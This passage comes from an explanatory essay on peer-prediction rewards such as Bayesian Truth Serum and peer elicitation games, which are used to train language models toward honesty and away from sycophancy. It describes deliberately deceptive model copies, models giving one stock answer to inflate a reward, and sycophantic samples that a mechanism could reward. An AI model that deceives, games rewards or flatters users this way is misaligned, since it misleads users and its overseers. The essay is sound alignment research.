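Dropping the prediction score led the model to give one answer to almost everything. With nothing to correct the predictions, an answer that is more common than predicted scores higher as it spreads. In the river example, if the predicted share of "yes" stays at 70% while "no" grows from 60% to 90% of the answers, the information score for "no" rises from 0.69 to 1.10. When the prompt also asked for a prediction, as it had in training, the model's flip rate fell by 24 points, and only the drop in accuracy revealed the failure.

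The success of the prediction score alone is harder to explain, because that score doesn't depend on the sample's answer. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two guesses. The first is that the prompt told the model it would be rewarded for answers more common than expected, and this may have influenced it even when it wasn't true. The second is that samples that give the majority answer may also predict the group better, so rewarding good predictions would reinforce the majority answer.

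The second guess seems more likely to me, and it suggests that the BTS result may not depend on anything specific to BTS. Before any training, the model answered 80% of the questions correctly under pressure, so its most common answer was probably right most of the time. Any reward that made it give that answer more consistently would have raised accuracy and reduced flips. Training on a simple majority vote would test this, but the study did not include it.

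Robust BTS is evidence against that explanation, since it rewards agreement with another sample and still failed. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture from this failure and the success of Peer Truth Serum that the key is giving rarer answers larger rewards, which BTS and Peer Truth Serum do but Robust BTS does not. The failure is strange in theory, because Robust BTS makes honesty an equilibrium in groups as small as three, a stronger guarantee than the other two offer. But Robust BTS also scores each response against only two others, which makes the reward much noisier, and this noise alone could explain the failure.

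### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

True/false questions are convenient for BTS because it has to count identical answers. Qiu and colleagues score whole written responses, including the reasoning. In the mechanism from the previous section, a response earns reward for helping an "expert", here a small language model, predict another response to the same question. The reward for the second response is

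ln P(first response | second response) − ln P(first response).

If seeing the second response raises the expert's probability for the first from 20% to 40%, the reward is ln 2 = 0.69. The expert also sees both models' responses to three earlier questions, so it can learn how they are related. The idea is that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but those others are less help in predicting the solver's answer.

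To test peer prediction as a training reward, the researchers damaged Llama 3.1 8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered thousands of questions. The researchers paired high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones and used DPO to train the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring ones. This restored most of the accuracy it had lost. The expert model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters, yet training on its scores worked better than training on ratings from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly. The same training changed little in an undamaged Llama, so the reward repaired dishonesty without adding knowledge.

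The same scores can rank models. Across 85 subjects, Llama 405B tended to score higher than the 70B version, and the 70B higher than the 8B. The scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02). In general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, meaning better answers tended to score worse, so the scores may work poorly for questions like the one about the Volga.

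The most surprising result is that a weaker expert is often better at catching deception. Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B, and counted how often the honest one scored higher:

| Expert | Honest copy scores higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM, 0.36 billion parameters | 79% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 77% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74% |
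| Mistral, 7 billion | 67% |

Their explanation is that a strong expert can mostly work out the answer itself, so it gains little from another model's response. A weak expert has to rely on that response, so a misleading one harms its prediction more. The trend isn't smooth, as the 3-billion-parameter expert shows, but it held for several groups of models. Ordinary judges did worse as the gap grew, and did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size.

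These deceptive models had instructions to write false but convincing answers. A sycophantic model instead repeats the user's error, and so do its copies. In their closest test to this case, Qiu and colleagues varied how many of four copies were deceptive. With Mistral 7B as the expert, the mechanism penalised a single deceptive copy but rewarded deception once two or more were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, it still mostly favoured honesty. If a user's message sways at least half the copies, the mechanism could therefore reward them for giving in, particularly as they would all give the same wrong answer.

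### Models that judge one another

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses different models as peers. One model answers a set of questions, and three others, each with about 7 billion parameters, judge whether each answer is right. Each judge's reward depends on how its verdicts compare with the other judges' verdicts. Over ten rounds, the procedure adjusts the probability of each verdict without changing any model's weights.

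The questions are split into two batches, and the reward for a pair of judges is the product of their scores on the two batches. The score for a batch is the number of answers both judges call right times the number both call wrong, minus the number only the first judge calls right times the number only the second calls right. If a batch has four answers and both judges call the same two right and the other two wrong, it scores 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, and two such batches earn 16. If both judges call every answer right, each batch scores 4 × 0 − 0 = 0, so they gain nothing from automatic approval.

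The majority vote improved on the best competing method in all four tests:

| Test | Best competing method | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

Much of the gain came from the weaker judges catching up with the strongest. On ARC-Challenge, two judges rose from below 60% to 86%, while the third went from 83% to 85%. On GPQA, even the improved score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. As with the method of Qiu and colleagues, no user put pressure on the models.

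### When the peers share the pressure

In their honesty proof, Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer. They justify this by noting that the models run separately, but separate models can still share a misconception learned from the same websites or read the same message from the same user. If a user declares two of the four answers in each batch right and the other two wrong, and every judge repeats those verdicts, each pair of judges earns 16, the same as a pair of perfect judges.

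Language models share many errors even without a user. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes-or-no questions and pooled 125 answers to each question. They tried five ways of combining the answers, including majority votes and votes weighted by confidence. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer. When several models got a mathematics problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also showed models random strings of characters, which had no correct answer, and made them pick A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed well above chance.

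Samples from one model should have even more in common. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made them wrong less often, but their errors were more concentrated on the same answers. Therefore, 64 samples may contain little more information than a few.

User pressure is another common cause of error. The BTS theory assumes that it affects the answer a sample reports but not the answer its reasoning reaches, which may be wrong. Islam and colleagues found that giving models back their pressure-free reasoning restored most of the lost answers on mathematical questions, which suggests that pressure often changes the reasoning too. If a sample's reasoning leads to the user's answer, reporting that answer is honest. BTS is designed to reward honest reports, so it offers no guarantee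 against this kind of sycophancy.

### Paying for surprise instead of agreement

One reply is that BTS rewards answers that are more common than predicted, rather than agreement itself. The samples make their predictions with the user's message in context, so if they all predict that the group will give in, giving in earns no extra reward.

The same idea could protect Qiu and colleagues' method if the expert also reads the user's message. Suppose a user gives a random opinion on a series of yes-or-no questions, and two models always repeat it. An expert that can't see the opinion gives each response a 50% chance beforehand and nearly 100% after seeing the other response, so the models get a reward of 0.69. An expert that can see the opinion and has learned that the models repeat it predicts both responses in advance, so they get no reward. Two honest models that are each right 80% of the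 time, with independent errors, get about 0.07 in either case. Honesty is therefore rewarded slightly more than sycophancy when the expert sees the message, but much less when it doesn't. However, the expert must be able to detect the pattern, which may rule out the very weak experts that were best at catching deception.

This removes the reward for repeating the user. It can also help when pressure has changed the samples' conclusions, but only if the right answer is still more common than predicted, as "yes" is in the river example when the predicted share is 30%. Prelec later developed this into the *surprisingly popular* method, which picks whichever answer is more common than people predicted. It can beat a majority vote if a minority knows the answer and knows that most people will get it wrong.

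Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the method on language models and found no such minority that they could rely on. On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, choosing the *less* surprisingly popular answer from the pooled models was right 80% of the time. On the other question sets it did no better than chance. They conclude that surprise points towards the truth on some tasks and away from it on others. The 80% figure is weak evidence, because it comes from only 35 questions, and the exam's makers had selected for questions that leading models got wrong. (The paper's own appendix also contradicts it, saying that the method brought large gains on this exam.)

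Their results for samples from a single model bear more directly on BTS training. Across five models and two question sets, switching from the majority answer to the surprisingly popular one changed accuracy by between −2 and +5 points, and the largest gain was about two questions out of 35. So without a user, surprise added little information beyond a majority vote. No one seems to have repeated the comparison with a user's message in the prompt, where the two methods might differ more. Doing so would take little extra compute because BTS training already generates the samples.

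### Different models as peers

A developer could also replace the copies with models from other companies, in the hope that their errors differ. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which supports the idea, had other models choose among 12 candidate answers from one strong model. Their consensus was more accurate than the strong model's most common answer on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 points. The paper attributes this to the models making different errors.

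Other studies find much less independence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The benefit of mixing models probably depends on the subject. A user's plausible objection is more like a legal question with one tempting wrong option than a competition problem with thousands of possible wrong answers.

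Mixing models also doesn't reduce the user's influence if they all read the same message, because models that would otherwise make different mistakes can all repeat the user's mistake. Islam and colleagues tested five reasoning models from different developers, and on average the models adopted a plainly stated wrong answer more than half the time.

### Peers that never saw the objection

The most direct remedy would be to hide the user's objection from the peers, which the studies above did not test. The model would answer after the objection as usual, while the peers would answer the original question in a fresh conversation. Repeating the user's view would then not increase the model's reward, because the objection could not influence the peers' answers.

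If the peers are copies of the model and the reward is for matching their answers, the model learns to ignore users. If 80% of the fresh copies say the Volga, the model maximizes its expected reward by saying the Volga too, even if the user has just supplied an atlas that shows otherwise. Mohsin and colleagues' reward, which compares answers with those given without pressure, has a similar weakness.

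If the peers are copies of the model, scoring its confidence would teach it never to change that confidence when a user objects. After the objection, the model would state its confidence in the Volga and receive the Brier score against a fresh peer's answer, so its best report is again the probability that the peer agrees. That probability is 80% before the objection and still about 80% afterwards, because the objection gives the model almost no information about how its copies would answer.

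With peers whose errors are independent of the user's, the best report does move. Suppose such a peer says the Volga 90% of the time when it's right and 40% of the time when it's wrong. In the first section's example, an objection should lower the model's confidence from 80% to 57%. The chance that the peer agrees falls as well:

- before the objection: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%
- after the objection: 0.57 × 0.9 + 0.43 × 0.4 = 68.5%.

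A developer who knows the peer's error rates can convert the second figure back into a confidence of (0.685 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 57%, using the same correction as for an unreliable grader. So in principle, a model could learn to give an objection the right weight on questions without an answer key.

The developer would have to estimate the error rates on similar questions with known answers, so the method would reduce the need for an answer key but not remove it. It also fails if the peers and the user share a misconception. A user who says "the Danube" may have picked up the error from the same sources as the peers. The peers would then tend to give the same wrong answer as the user, and the model would learn to trust objections too much. People who have looked up the answer would make better peers than language models in such cases, but they are much more expensive.
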